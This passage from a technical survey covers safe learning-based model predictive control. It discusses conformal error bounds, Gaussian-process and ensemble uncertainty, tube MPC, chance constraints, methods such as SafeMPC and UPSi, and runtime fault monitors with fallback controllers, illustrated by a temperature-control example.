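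Engineers can also search for runs in which the model and the real system differ too much. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) expresses the closeness of a model and its implementation as a logical formula, so existing tools can search for runs that violate it. On a physical plant, every step of the search is an experiment, so the search needs safety limits.

### Bounds from assumed smoothness

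A measured error also limits the errors nearby if the error can't change too fast. Suppose it changes by at most $L_e$ per unit of distance, which makes $L_e$ a Lipschitz constant of the error. If the error at a measured point $z_i$ is $e_i$, then at any other point $z$

$$|e(z)|\le |e_i|+L_e\,\|z-z_i\|.$$

Every measurement gives such a bound, and engineers can use the smallest. Sensor noise adds to it.

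In the temperature example, the true constant is 0.05. If the data stop at 6 degrees, where the error is 0.3, the bound at 10 degrees is $0.3+0.05\times4=0.5$, which equals the true error. If the engineers guess 0.02 instead, the bound is 0.38, which is too small. The one-step controller from the first section would then plan against a limit of 9.62, and the plant would settle at about 10.13, above the real limit of 10. A guess that is too high only reduces performance. With a constant of 0.2, the bound is 1.1 and the plant settles at about 9.4.

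Estimates of the model error's Lipschitz constant from data tend to be too low, which is unsafe. The steepest change between noise-free measurements can be smaller than the true constant but never larger. For example, the two-neuron network from the previous section is exactly right up to 6 degrees, so measurements in that range give a constant of zero and a predicted error of zero everywhere, but the real error at 10 degrees is 0.4. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor leaves it at zero. Where a plant changes abruptly, as when the cart hit the wall, no finite constant is large enough.

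Other methods assume a different kind of smoothness but depend on a similar number. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, start with at least one control known to be safe and use a kernel to estimate how safe similar controls are. They try a new control only if a cautious estimate of its safety is high enough, and the known safe set grows as data arrive. The cautious estimate needs an upper limit on the complexity of the unknown function. Engineers who don't know the limit can overestimate it, which keeps the method safe but slows exploration. An underestimate would void the guarantee. The method also needs a way to return the plant to its starting conditions, which may be impossible once a chemical reaction has gone too far. Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-dimensional system.

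### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the smoothness of the plant or the form of the model. It turns past errors into a bound for the next one in four steps:

1. Train the model and then leave it unchanged.
2. Record $n$ new runs, called calibration runs, and give each one a score, such as its largest prediction error.
3. Choose an acceptable probability $d$ that the bound will fail, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
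4. Use the score at rank $(n+1)(1-d)$, rounded up, as the bound for the next run.

With 99 calibration runs and $d=0.05$, the rank is $100\times0.95=95$, so the bound is the 95th smallest score. If the new run resembles the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the bound.

A smaller $d$ needs more runs. For $d=0.001$, 99 runs give a rank of 100, but there are only 99 scores, so the only valid bound is infinite. A finite bound needs at least 999 runs, and with exactly 999 it is the largest score.

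The bound can be valid even when the model is poor, but as Fan and colleagues point out for simulated systems, an inaccurate model gives a wider interval at the same stated probability. That probability is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so coverage with a particular set can be lower. With 99 runs and $d=0.05$, the actual coverage typically varies by about two percentage points, and it varies more with fewer runs. Lützow and colleagues compared their method with ones that reserved some of the 200 runs for conformal calibration, only 12 of them for the drone. In the drone tests, their method covered at least 90% of new runs in all 50 repetitions, while the conformal methods fell below 90% in up to 12 and 16 repetitions.

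MPC needs an error bound that holds over the whole horizon. If a one-step bound fails independently 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in ten steps is about 40%. Engineers can divide the allowed failure probability $d$ by the number of steps. A ten-step plan with $d=0.05$ then uses 0.005 per step and needs at least 199 calibration samples. They can also score whole runs, so that one bound covers all the steps together.

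### How MPC breaks the condition

The counting argument requires the new run and the calibration runs to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent runs from one unchanging process meet this requirement, but replacing the controller after calibration usually violates it.

In the temperature example, the old controller stayed within a degree of the target, so calibrating on its runs gives an error bound of at most 0.05. The new MPC lets the plant drift towards 10 degrees to save cooling, and the model's error there is 0.5. More runs of the old controller would not change the bound, because they would cover the same temperatures.

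Model exploitation makes this worse, because the optimiser tends to choose plans whose predicted results are better than the real ones. If the bound holds for 95% of the plans a planner considers, it can fail for far more than 5% of the plans the planner chooses.

One reply is to adapt the bound during operation. After each step, the controller updates the failure probability that it uses to choose the rank:

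$$d_{t+1}=d_t+\gamma\,(d-\text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $d_t$ and so widens the next bound. The long-run share of misses approaches $d$ even if the plant or the controller changes. With $\gamma=0.01$ and $d=0.05$, it is within about one percentage point of the target after 10,000 steps.

However, the bound widens only after a miss, and misses can cluster when the plant is close to a limit. A wide bound can also leave MPC without a valid plan. In this example, five misses in a row reduce $d_t$ to 0.0025, which is too low for 99 calibration scores to give a finite bound.

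Engineers can make the bound robust to a limited shift. If the change of controller can shift the probability of any event by at most $\epsilon$, they can subtract $\epsilon$ from $d$. With 99 runs, $d=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.03$, they would take the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. This widens the bound from the start, and engineers can't estimate $\epsilon$ from the calibration runs. If $\epsilon$ is as large as $d$, the method gives no bound. In the temperature example, the old and new operating ranges may not overlap, in which case $\epsilon$ is 1.

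Engineers who know how often the new controller visits each region can give more weight to calibration runs from the regions it visits most often. This fails in regions with no calibration runs. Learning a smaller part of the model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Drgoňa and colleagues describe a method that predicts the motion of other vehicles by learning only their likely steering and acceleration, computing their paths from physical equations and then applying conformal prediction. The predicted paths are physically possible, but the error bound still holds only if the traffic is similar to that in the calibration data.

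### Calibrating on the controller's own runs

The most direct way to measure the gap is to freeze the controller and calibrate the error bounds on runs it produced. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) do this for neural-network controllers, not MPC, in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. They learn a model of the dynamics, use 1,000 runs to find an error bound for each future step, and draw a set of that size around each predicted state. They then check whether any of these sets touches the unsafe region from another 2,000 starting states.

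If a fraction $v$ of $N$ starting states passes, their lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

$$\left(v-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-d)(1-\delta).$$

The square root term accounts for the limited number of starting states. With the paper's settings of $d=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $N=2{,}000$, the result is at most about 83%, even if every starting state passes. The theorem also assumes that the conformal bound holds with 90% probability from each individual starting state, but the standard method guarantees this probability only on average over starting states. Subtracting $d$ from the bracketed term, instead of multiplying that term by $1-d$, would avoid the assumption and change the result little when almost every starting state passes.

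Ma and colleagues also train the controller to keep these sets small and away from the unsafe region. They tested it in seven simulated settings, including a pole balanced on a cart, lane following and drones, but not on hardware. On the cart, their method guaranteed a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. On the drones, two comparison methods had guarantees of similar length, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost in place. On other tasks, some methods earned higher rewards but were much less safe.

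Engineers could apply the same procedure to a frozen MPC controller, since it too maps each measured state to an input. But if they then use the new bound to set the controller's safety margin, they change the controller, and its next runs may visit different states. They have to calibrate again with the new margin, and perhaps repeat this several times.

### Pixels to Proofs

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to MPC that observes the plant only through camera images. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, with 5 or 12 entries in the tests with safety limits. A second network predicts how these numbers change when the robot acts. The safety limits apply to physical quantities such as the gripper's height, so a third network learns from labelled images which numbers correspond to unsafe states.

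They calibrate three things:

- The error of a one-step prediction. The bound is an ellipsoid, and the planner adds up these ellipsoids over the horizon, allowing for the corrections that a feedback controller will make.
- The threshold of the network that recognises unsafe states, so that it misses few of them.
- The region that contains 90% of the calibration states. The planner has to keep every predicted set inside it.

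The region is meant to handle distribution shift, but it doesn't guarantee exchangeability, which the theorem assumes. The calibration data came from the same kind of expert runs as the training data, not from the new planner. The region also restricts only the states, so the planner can still combine a familiar state with an unfamiliar action.

The calibration sets contained between 40,000 and 100,000 one-step transitions for each task. Nath and colleagues allowed a failure probability of 10% for two tasks and 40% for the third, which involves a rope, so the guarantee for the rope task is at best 60%. They tested the planner in simulation from 35 random starts per task. The table compares the planner with a version that has the same limits but no margins for prediction error.

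| Task | Safe, with margins | Safe and successful, with margins | Safe, without margins | Safe and successful, without margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm with a forbidden range of angles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Arm moving a cube below a height limit | 94% | 94% | 31% | 28% |
| Two arms moving a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 89% | 69% | 61% |

The margins helped greatly with the cube and the rope but made little difference for the two-joint arm. A planner with no safety limits reached the goal in every rope run but hit the obstacle in almost half of them. An existing safety filter that uses learned images in a similar way matched the new planner on the two-joint arm, but kept only 37% of rope runs and no cube runs safe.

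The planner took about 0.36 seconds per step on the first two tasks and 0.65 on the rope, using a powerful desktop graphics processor. The rope data have 20 steps per second, so the planner would be about 13 times too slow to run at that rate.

Nath and colleagues used two real KUKA arms to stretch and move a rope towards a goal image. They ran the planner without the conformal bounds or the safety limits, so the trials show that the learned model can guide real arms but leave the safety guarantee untested outside simulation.

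### Rare failures

Even when the test conditions match operation perfectly, testing can miss rare failures, just as it can miss rare modes. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $N$ hours is

$$e^{-\lambda N},$$

which falls to 5% when $\lambda N$ is about 3. After $N$ hours without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/N$, but they can't claim a lower one.

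To support a rate of one failure in a million hours, testers need about three million failure-free hours. One machine running continuously would take 342 years, and a thousand machines would take about four months. If one failure occurs during testing, they need about 4.7 million hours in total.

The same arithmetic applies to runs. The rope planner's 35 safe runs are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%. A conformal bound calibrated on 999 runs fails once in 1,000 runs on average across calibration sets, but engineers need about 3,000 runs to be 95% confident that the bound from their own set meets that rate. Hours recorded before a retraining were recorded with a different controller, and simulated hours measure the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the real one.

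Engineers can reduce the testing needed by combining protections. If the model's error exceeds its bound once in 1,000 hours, and a backup fails to contain one in 1,000 of those events, dangerous failures occur about once in a million hours. Engineers can support the first figure with about 3,000 hours in which the error stays within its bound, and the second with about 3,000 events that the backup contains. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. A faulty sensor that misleads both the controller and the backup would make the real rate much higher.

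## Estimating uncertainty during operation and keeping a margin from the limits

A bound on the model's error protects the plant only if the controller leaves room for that error. Engineers leave this room by constraint tightening, where the controller plans against stricter limits than the real ones. A single fixed margin has to cover the worst error anywhere in the operating range, so it also restricts the controller in states that the model predicts well. Many controllers therefore estimate the uncertainty of each prediction while they plan, usually with a Gaussian process (GP) or an ensemble of neural networks.

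### The variance of a Gaussian process

The earlier section on model types gave the formula for a GP's mean prediction. Its variance at a point $s$ (a state and input together) is

$$\mathrm{var}(s)=k(s,s)-k(s,Z)\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,k(Z,s),$$

in the same notation. The term $k(s,s)$ is the variance before any data arrive, and the rest is the reduction that the data bring.

Suppose a GP learns the self-heating in the temperature example from a single reading, taken at a deviation of 1 degree with a noise of 0.1 degrees. The kernel has a width of one degree and a prior standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. After the reading, the GP's standard deviation is 0.10 degrees at a deviation of 1, 0.40 at 2 and 0.50 from 4 upwards. At a deviation of 8, the mean prediction is about zero, so a band of two standard deviations runs from about −1.0 to 1.0 degrees and contains the true self-heating of 0.8.

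The band is this wide only because of the kernel, since the variance formula uses the locations of the data but not the recorded values. If engineers fit the kernel to readings within a degree of the target, where self-heating never exceeds 0.1, the prior standard deviation might be 0.1. The band at 8 would then extend only 0.2 degrees either side of the prediction, and the true value would lie eight standard deviations from it.

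Of the GP bounds that hold over the whole input range at once, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, use a theorem which states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is never larger than $\beta$ standard deviations, where

$$\beta = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

$\gamma$ measures how much could be learned from the data about the unknown function, and $B$ is an upper limit on that function's complexity, as measured by the kernel. The theorem assumes that the noise has no heavier tails than a Gaussian and that the engineers know $B$. If their value of $B$ is too low by 1, the band is one standard deviation too narrow everywhere. Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025) note in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* that tight upper limits are hard to obtain. In practice,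 engineers can estimate a lower limit from data and add a margin.

The kernel must also suit the function. The straight line $0.1x$ breaks the assumption under the Gaussian kernel above, because functions of finite complexity under that kernel can approximate the line arbitrarily closely, but none equals it on any interval. Adding a linear term to the kernel solves this, and Koller and colleagues' kernel has one. However, they consider the theoretical $\beta$ conservative and use a fixed value of 2 in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their results.

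### Noise and disagreement in an ensemble

In a probabilistic ensemble, the networks' predicted variances estimate the plant's noise, while the spread of their predicted means reflects a lack of data.

Suppose five networks model the temperature example and each predicts a noise of 0.1 degrees. Near the target, where there is plenty of data, their means differ by about 0.01. At a deviation of 8, where there is no data, they predict 8.4, 8.6, 8.8, 9.0 and 9.2 for the next step. Their average is correct, but the standard deviation of the five means is 0.28, almost three times the noise. A controller can use this disagreement as a warning that the prediction is unreliable.

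Disagreement between the networks can fail as a warning because they share their data and usually their structure. Suppose all five had learned the two-neuron network from the section on proofs, which is exact up to 6 degrees and flat above. At 10 degrees they would agree, and each would be wrong by 0.4. The noise estimate can fail too, because the variance output is also an extrapolation far from the data. If the five networks predicted a noise of 1 degree at a deviation of 8, their disagreement of 0.28 would seem small by comparison.

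### Turning an error bound into a margin

In the temperature example, as in the previous section, the learned model needs a disturbance $w$ of up to 0.5 degrees to cover the plant's behaviour over the whole permitted range:

$$x'=1.05x+u+w,\qquad |w|\le 0.5.$$

The controller plans with the model alone, $z'=1.05z+v$, where $z$ is the planned deviation and $v$ the planned input. If it sends $v$ to the plant unchanged, the gap $e=x-z$ follows $e'=1.05e+w$. After five steps the gap can reach 2.76 degrees. (The first section's bound for the same five steps was 3.05, because it multiplied the gap by the plant's growth factor of 1.1. Here, $w$ already includes the plant's faster growth.)

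The plan would have to stay below 7.24 at its fifth step to be safe. With a 15-step horizon, the possible gap exceeds 10 degrees, and no plan meets the tightened limits.

This calculation is too pessimistic, because the controller will measure the temperature after every step and correct it. Engineers include the correction in the plan by fixing a feedback rule in advance:

$$u=v-0.55\,(x-z).$$

The gap now follows $e'=0.5e+w$. If it is at most 1 degree at one step, it is at most $0.5+0.5=1$ degree at the next, so it never exceeds 1 degree after that. The band around the plan that must contain the plant is called a tube.

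| Step | Largest gap without feedback | Largest gap with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2.16 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 0.97 |

The plant stays between −10 and 10 if the plan stays between −9 and 9. The correction can be as large as $0.55\times1=0.55$ in either direction and the actuator's limits are ±2, so the planned input must stay between −1.45 and 1.45. The bound of 0.5 on $w$ holds only inside the permitted range, but the tube keeps the plant there, so the bound also holds at the next step.

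In theory, a correction factor of 1.05 would work better because it would cancel the old gap at every step, keeping the gap to at most 0.5 and the correction to at most 0.525. But it would also pass almost twice as much sensor noise to the actuator.

### Keeping a valid plan at every step

The argument for recursive feasibility in the first section reuses the previous plan with one input added at the end. This argument fails with a learned model because the plant doesn't reach the predicted state.

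The tube fixes this by letting the solver start the new plan at any $z$ within 1 degree of the measured deviation $x$, rather than at $x$ itself. After one step, the plant is within 1 degree of the old plan's next state, so the old plan, without its first input, is still a permitted choice.

The plan still needs an input to add at the end that keeps the model within the tightened range from −9 to 9. The whole range can serve as the terminal set, since holding the model at 9 degrees takes a cooling input of only 0.45, and 1.45 is available. In the worst case, the plan is at 9 and the plant is at 10. The controller then cools by 0.45 for the plan and 0.55 for the gap between plan and plant, and the plant goes to $1.1\times10-1.0=10$. With the same faulty model, the one-step controller in the first section let the plant settle at 10.53.

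If the solver had to start from the measured state, it could fail to find a plan even though the plant is safe. This would happen with a planned state of 9 and a measured state of 9.8, because the measured state already exceeds the tightened limit of 9.

The method has no solution for the weak actuator from the first section, whose input can be at most 0.5. The correction alone needs 0.55, and no other correction factor helps, because cancelling an error of 0.5 in the wrong direction takes all of the available input. Yet the actuator can keep the plant within 5 degrees of the target indefinitely. The method fails because the fixed bound assumes that the error can be as large everywhere as it is at 10 degrees. With the bound $|w|\le0.05|x|$ instead, the error at a deviation of 5 degrees is at most 0.25. The model's growth there is also 0.25, so the actuator can just cancel both together, and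 engineers recover the full range from −5 to 5 degrees.

Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen (2019), in *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees*, prove that ordinary MPC with a GP model satisfies its constraints without a tube or a terminal set if the model's error is bounded and their other conditions hold. Omitting the tube and terminal set may mean the controller works from fewer starting states. They tested the method in simulation.

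### Worst-case margins and chance constraints

The 1-degree margin covers every possible sequence of errors up to 0.5. A chance constraint instead requires only that each limit holds with a stated probability. Scampicchio and colleagues write that worst-case methods need bounded noise and can be too cautious, while chance constraints allow unbounded noise and give smaller margins.

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, require each state limit to hold with a chosen probability at each step. They treat every predicted state as Gaussian and use a linear approximation to pass its mean and variance to the next step. They choose feedback gains in advance to keep the variance from growing too fast. These approximations reduce computation but give up strict guarantees. The controller ran on real miniature race cars, sending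 a command every 20 milliseconds, and improved performance and safety over a controller without the Gaussian process.

Requiring the system to stay within its limits with high probability at each step can allow many violations over a long run. At 50 commands a second, a requirement of 99.9% per step permits one violation every 20 seconds on average.

Model error also differs from random noise because it pushes in the same direction at every step. Suppose engineers treat the error of 0.5 in the temperature example as two standard deviations of random noise. A 95% chance constraint then needs a margin of $1.64\times0.25=0.41$ degrees, so the one-step controller plans against 9.59. The plant settles at 10.09 and exceeds the limit at every step, rather than at the one step in twenty that the constraint allows. The GP's 95% describes how plausible different plants are, given the data, and the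 controller runs on only one of them.

Koller and colleagues aim for a probability that covers the whole run. Their method, SafeMPC, draws an ellipsoid around the predicted state at each step and computes the next one in four stages:

1. Pass the ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the known part of the model.
2. Add the GP's error bound, $\beta$ standard deviations, at the centre.
3. Add a bound on the errors that the approximation makes away from the centre, which uses Lipschitz constants.
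4. Draw a single ellipsoid around the result.

Every ellipsoid must lie inside the limits, and the last must lie inside a safe region where a simple backup controller can hold the plant. The solver isn't guaranteed to find a new plan at each step, so when it finds none, the controller continues with the previous plan and then switches to the backup. Koller and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the plant never breaks a limit, however long it runs. The proof can cover any running time because their plant has no random disturbances. The only unknown is a fixed function, so if the GP's error bound is right, it is right at every step.

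SafeMPC became too cautious when its plans were long. On a simulated pendulum, it had to explore while always keeping a path back to the safe region. It learned most with four-step plans. With five steps, the ellipsoid bounding the final predicted state was so large that few paths met the safety requirement.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, compared SafeMPC with cautious MPC on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole and stop just before the end of a rail. SafeMPC made a two-step plan for safety and a longer plan for performance, and both plans shared their first input. Each setting had 48 runs, and the costs are averages over the successful ones.

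| Steps in the performance plan | Failed runs, cautious MPC | Cost, cautious MPC | Failed runs, SafeMPC | Cost, SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

The type of margin may not explain the whole difference. Cautious MPC had no safe region to return to and no fallback when the solver failed, and Koller and colleagues suggest these gaps caused many of its failures. They also designed the backup controller from the true equations of the cart, which engineers relying on a learned model wouldn't have. Finally, 48 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

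### UPSi: a certainty limit for neural networks

GPs become slow with large data sets, so *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar method, UPSi, on an ensemble of neural networks. UPSi is a safety filter, which checks commands from another controller, here one that is still learning by trial and error. At each step UPSi looks for a safe plan whose first input is as close as possible to the proposed command, and sends that input to the plant.

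UPSi treats noise and ignorance differently. The noise determines the width of the tube. Ignorance doesn't widen the tube at all, but the plan may not enter states where there is too much of it. For each state variable, UPSi computes roughly the ratio

$$G=\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance}+\text{variance of the networks' means}}.$$

The ratio is close to 1 where the networks agree and close to 0 where they disagree strongly. The certain set contains the states and inputs where $G$, averaged over the state variables, is at least a chosen threshold. With one variable and a threshold of 0.9, the networks' means may vary by at most a third of the noise. In the ensemble example above, $G$ is 0.11 at a deviation of 8, so the plan could not reach that deviation until the networks had more data.

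This limit is meant to prevent model exploitation, in which the optimiser chooses a plan because a model error in a region without data makes the plan look better than it is. It works only if the networks' predictions disagree in that region. Averaging over many state variables weakens the test. With twelve variables and a threshold of 0.9, the predictions could disagree completely on one variable and still pass if they agreed fully on the other eleven, since $11/12\approx0.92$.

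Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the plant can reach, under these assumptions:

- The plant's noise is bounded.
- Inside the certain set, the networks never underestimate the noise.
- Inside the certain set, the average prediction is exactly right.
- The dynamics and the noise change smoothly, with known Lipschitz constants.

The third assumption is the most important because it implies that the networks are accurate when they agree. The five identical two-neuron networks would satisfy the threshold at 10 degrees but break this assumption. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that it typically holds if the networks are flexible enough. The proof that a valid plan always exists needs further assumptions, including that replanning never produces a wider tube than the old plan had.

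A simulated cart with a pole stayed inside the tube in all 100,000 runs, but every run started from the same state, the networks had plenty of data, and the noise bound and Lipschitz constants were known.

For the main experiments, they simplified the method and gave up the formal guarantee:

- The plan includes no feedback, so the tube can grow as in the middle column of the table above.
- The tube leaves out the error from approximating the dynamics as linear.
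- Only the planned states must lie in the certain set, not the whole tube around them.
- The limits are soft, with heavy penalties for violations.
- The terminal set is a shape fitted around states where earlier problems had a solution, and nobody proved that it is invariant.

They tested this version in simulation on a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a drone, with eight repetitions each. They compared it with XMPSC, an older filter that also uses an ensemble but has no certainty limit.

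| | Pendulum | Cart with pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Certainty threshold | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Nominal probability that the tube contains the state | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Steps without a solution, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a solution, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Solving time per step, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi led to fewer violations during training than XMPSC, especially on the cart and the drone, and the controllers learned their tasks about as well as without a filter. Frauenknecht and colleagues think XMPSC did worse because nothing prevents it from exploiting model errors, though the two filters differ in more than the certainty limit. UPSi also intervened more often. On the drone, it changed at least 81% of the commands in the final evaluation, but each time by as little as the constraints allowed.

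The researchers tuned the tube's probability for each task. The drone's 40% is less risky than it looks because it applies to all twelve state variables at once. For a single limit, such as roll angle, the margin is 3.2 standard deviations, which Gaussian noise exceeds less than once in 1,000 steps. The pendulum's 70% covers only two variables, so its margin is just 1.6 standard deviations, which noise would exceed on one side about 6% of the time.

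UPSi is currently too slow for real use on fast plants. It took up to 26 seconds to compute a command for the simulated drone, and a real drone would crash in that time. It is fast enough only for the pendulum, for which it computes up to 25 commands a second. Frauenknecht and colleagues name the slow solver and the simplifications as the main limitations.

### When margins are too wide

A margin that is too wide can make a task impossible. Dubied and colleagues write that earlier worst-case methods for GPs, including Koller and colleagues' SafeMPC, are "often overly conservative" because their sets of predicted states can grow exponentially. This can happen even when the plant is stable. If the rotating plant from the section on proofs also shrank its state by 10% per step, the boxes drawn around the set would still grow by 27% per step. SafeMPC uses ellipsoids, which can rotate without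 growing, but its errors from linear approximation accumulate and can cause the same growth.

Dubied and colleagues first search for a way of measuring distance under which the feedback provably shrinks every gap. If they find one, a single number, its size, is enough to describe the tube, and the controller can predict this number along with the plan. The size depends on the GP's error bound at the planned states, so the tube is narrow where the model is accurate. In the temperature example with the error bound $0.05|x|$, a plan that stays at a deviation $z$ needs a margin of $z/9$. This margin is 1 degree at a deviation of 9, as before, but half a degree at 4.5 and zero at the target.

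Dubied and colleagues' controller also learns while it runs, which can invalidate old plans. Suppose the GP first bounds the growth factor in the temperature example between 1.00 and 1.10, then between 1.06 and 1.12 after new readings. The new range is narrower, but its upper end is higher, so a plan that was barely valid may no longer be valid. They therefore keep the older GP models and use the overlap of all the models' bounds, here 1.06 to 1.10. The overlap contains the true value whenever all the bounds do, and new data can never widen it. This lets them prove recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction with a chosen probability. The proof still needs the complexity limit $B$, and for some plants the search for a suitable distance fails. They tested the method on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane near the ground.

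Engineers can also learn the margin directly from data. *Dynamic Tube MPC* (Compton, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) does this for ARCHER, a one-legged hopping robot. The planner treats the robot as a point whose velocity it can choose, and a separate controller makes the real robot follow the point. The robot follows slow paths more closely than fast ones, so the margin it needs depends on the plan.

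They simulated 409,600 runs of 20 seconds each and trained a neural network to predict the distance between the robot and the point over the next 25 steps. Its inputs are the planned motion and the errors of the last 25 steps, which help it to tell a growing error from a shrinking one. Training penalises a margin that is too small nine times as heavily as one that is too large, so the network learns a margin that contains the error about 90% of the time. (The paper prints these two weights the other way round, but its reported coverage of at least 90% on unseen runs fits this version.)

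In simulation, the robot had to pass through a narrow gap. With a fixed margin that covered 90% of the errors at speeds up to 0.2 metres per second, the planner found no way through. With the speed limited to 0.04 metres per second, a smaller fixed margin was enough, and the robot took about 40 seconds. With the learned margin, the robot took about 20 seconds because the planner slowed it down only near the gap.

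The method also ran on the real robot, replanning ten times a second. Compton and colleagues show two trials in which the robot passed between obstacles without a collision and slowed down in the narrow parts. To prepare for differences between the simulator and the real robot, they had varied physical properties in the simulation, for example by moving the centre of mass up to 5 millimetres. This widened the margins.

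A margin that covers 90% of errors offers no guarantee. The optimiser can also exploit the margin network, as it can a dynamics model, by choosing motions for which the predicted margin is too small. Compton and colleagues say the main limitation is that the random training motions differ from the planner's own. They shaped the random motions to resemble real plans, and suggest training on the planner's solutions instead.

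## Fallback when the model or the solver cannot be trusted

A safety margin covers model errors up to the size engineers allowed for. Larger errors can still occur, and no margin helps if the solver crashes. The controller therefore needs a fallback, another source of commands that engineers have prepared and checked in advance. It also needs a monitor, a program that detects when to use the fallback.

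### Events that call for a fallback

- The plant leaves the range of the training data. The simplest monitor compares each state and input with the lowest and highest recorded values. This misses gaps inside the range, such as a combination of high temperature and high flow that never occurred together. Engineers can also use the uncertainty estimates from the previous section, and can check the planned states as well as the current one.
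- The prediction error exceeds its verified bound. The monitor compares each measurement with the prediction from one step earlier, so it can raise an alarm only after the error has happened.
- The solver finds no plan that meets the limits. It usually reports this itself, but a nonlinear solver can also stop without a plan when a valid one exists.
- The solver runs late. A watchdog timer, which runs separately from the solver, raises an alarm if no command arrives by the deadline. Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Learning-Based Non-Linear Model Predictive Control through Recurrent Neural Network Modeling*, timed a conventional MPC solver on a simulated robot arm. A solution took 35 milliseconds on average, but the standard deviation was 270 milliseconds, so a few took far longer.
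- A sensor fails. Engineers can compare it with a second sensor, or check for impossible values and sudden jumps.

A monitor for one of these events can miss another. Suppose the temperature sensor in the worked example sticks at 8 degrees while the input is zero. The learned model predicts 8.4 for the next step and the sensor reads 8.0. The 0.4 gap is within the verified bound of 0.5, so the prediction monitor never triggers, even as the real deviation passes 10. A check for readings that never change would catch this, because a working sensor's readings vary with noise.

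### Missed faults and false alarms

A monitor usually computes a score for how unusual the situation is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) uses conformal prediction to set this threshold for controllers that estimate the plant's state from camera images. In one simulation, an aircraft taxied along a runway using a network trained on images of clear mornings. When rain began, the network's estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

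The method calibrates the monitor on recorded runs that contain faults, using the score at the moment each fault begins. With 39 recorded faults, for example, the monitor could raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds the fourth lowest of their scores. If the next fault resembles the recorded ones, conformal prediction gives a 4 in 40 chance, or 10%, that its score is too low to trigger an alarm. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% takes about 100 recorded faults. With fewer, the monitor would have to raise an alarm at every step.

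The guarantee limits missed faults but not false alarms, which depend on how well the score separates faults from normal operation. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 steps, and the monitor detects 99% of faults but raises an alarm in 1% of normal steps. It raises about 100 false alarms for each correct one, and operators may start to ignore it.

How much a false alarm matters depends on the fallback it triggers. Following an older plan for one step may do almost no harm, while landing a drone ends its mission. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* argues that researchers should report how often a robot uses its fallback as well as its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping isn't useful.

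Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but uses up time that the fallback may need.

### How much time the fallback has

Suppose the solver in the temperature example crashes at a deviation of 8, and the actuator keeps its last command, which was zero. The deviation grows to 8.8, then 9.68, then 10.65, so the backup must act by the third input. If it applies full cooling of 2 at 9.68, the next deviation is 8.65.

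A watchdog that waits for two missed commands would be just fast enough here. From a deviation of 9, two missed commands would take the plant to 9.9 and then 10.89, which is over the limit before the backup acts. From 9.5, even one missed command would take it over the limit. The permitted delay depends on the state, so engineers have to set it for the worst state the plant is allowed to reach, or keep the plant out of states where the delay would be too long.

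The possible responses differ in how much work engineers do beforehand and in which model they depend on.

| Response | Prepared in advance | Computed at each step | Model it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last verified plan | Terminal set and a controller for it | A check of any new plan | The planning model |
| Softened limits | Penalty weights | The MPC problem with extra variables | The planning model |
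| Predictive safety filter | Small terminal set | An optimisation over the whole horizon | A multi-step model |
| Control barrier function | The barrier function | A small one-step optimisation | A one-step model |
| Reachability filter | The largest safe set | A look-up of the stored result | The model used to compute the set |
| Predictive shielding | Backup controller and its safe region | A simulation of the backup | A multi-step model |
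| Simplex | Backup controller and the states it can recover from | A test of whether to switch | A simple model, which can be separate |

### Following the last verified plan

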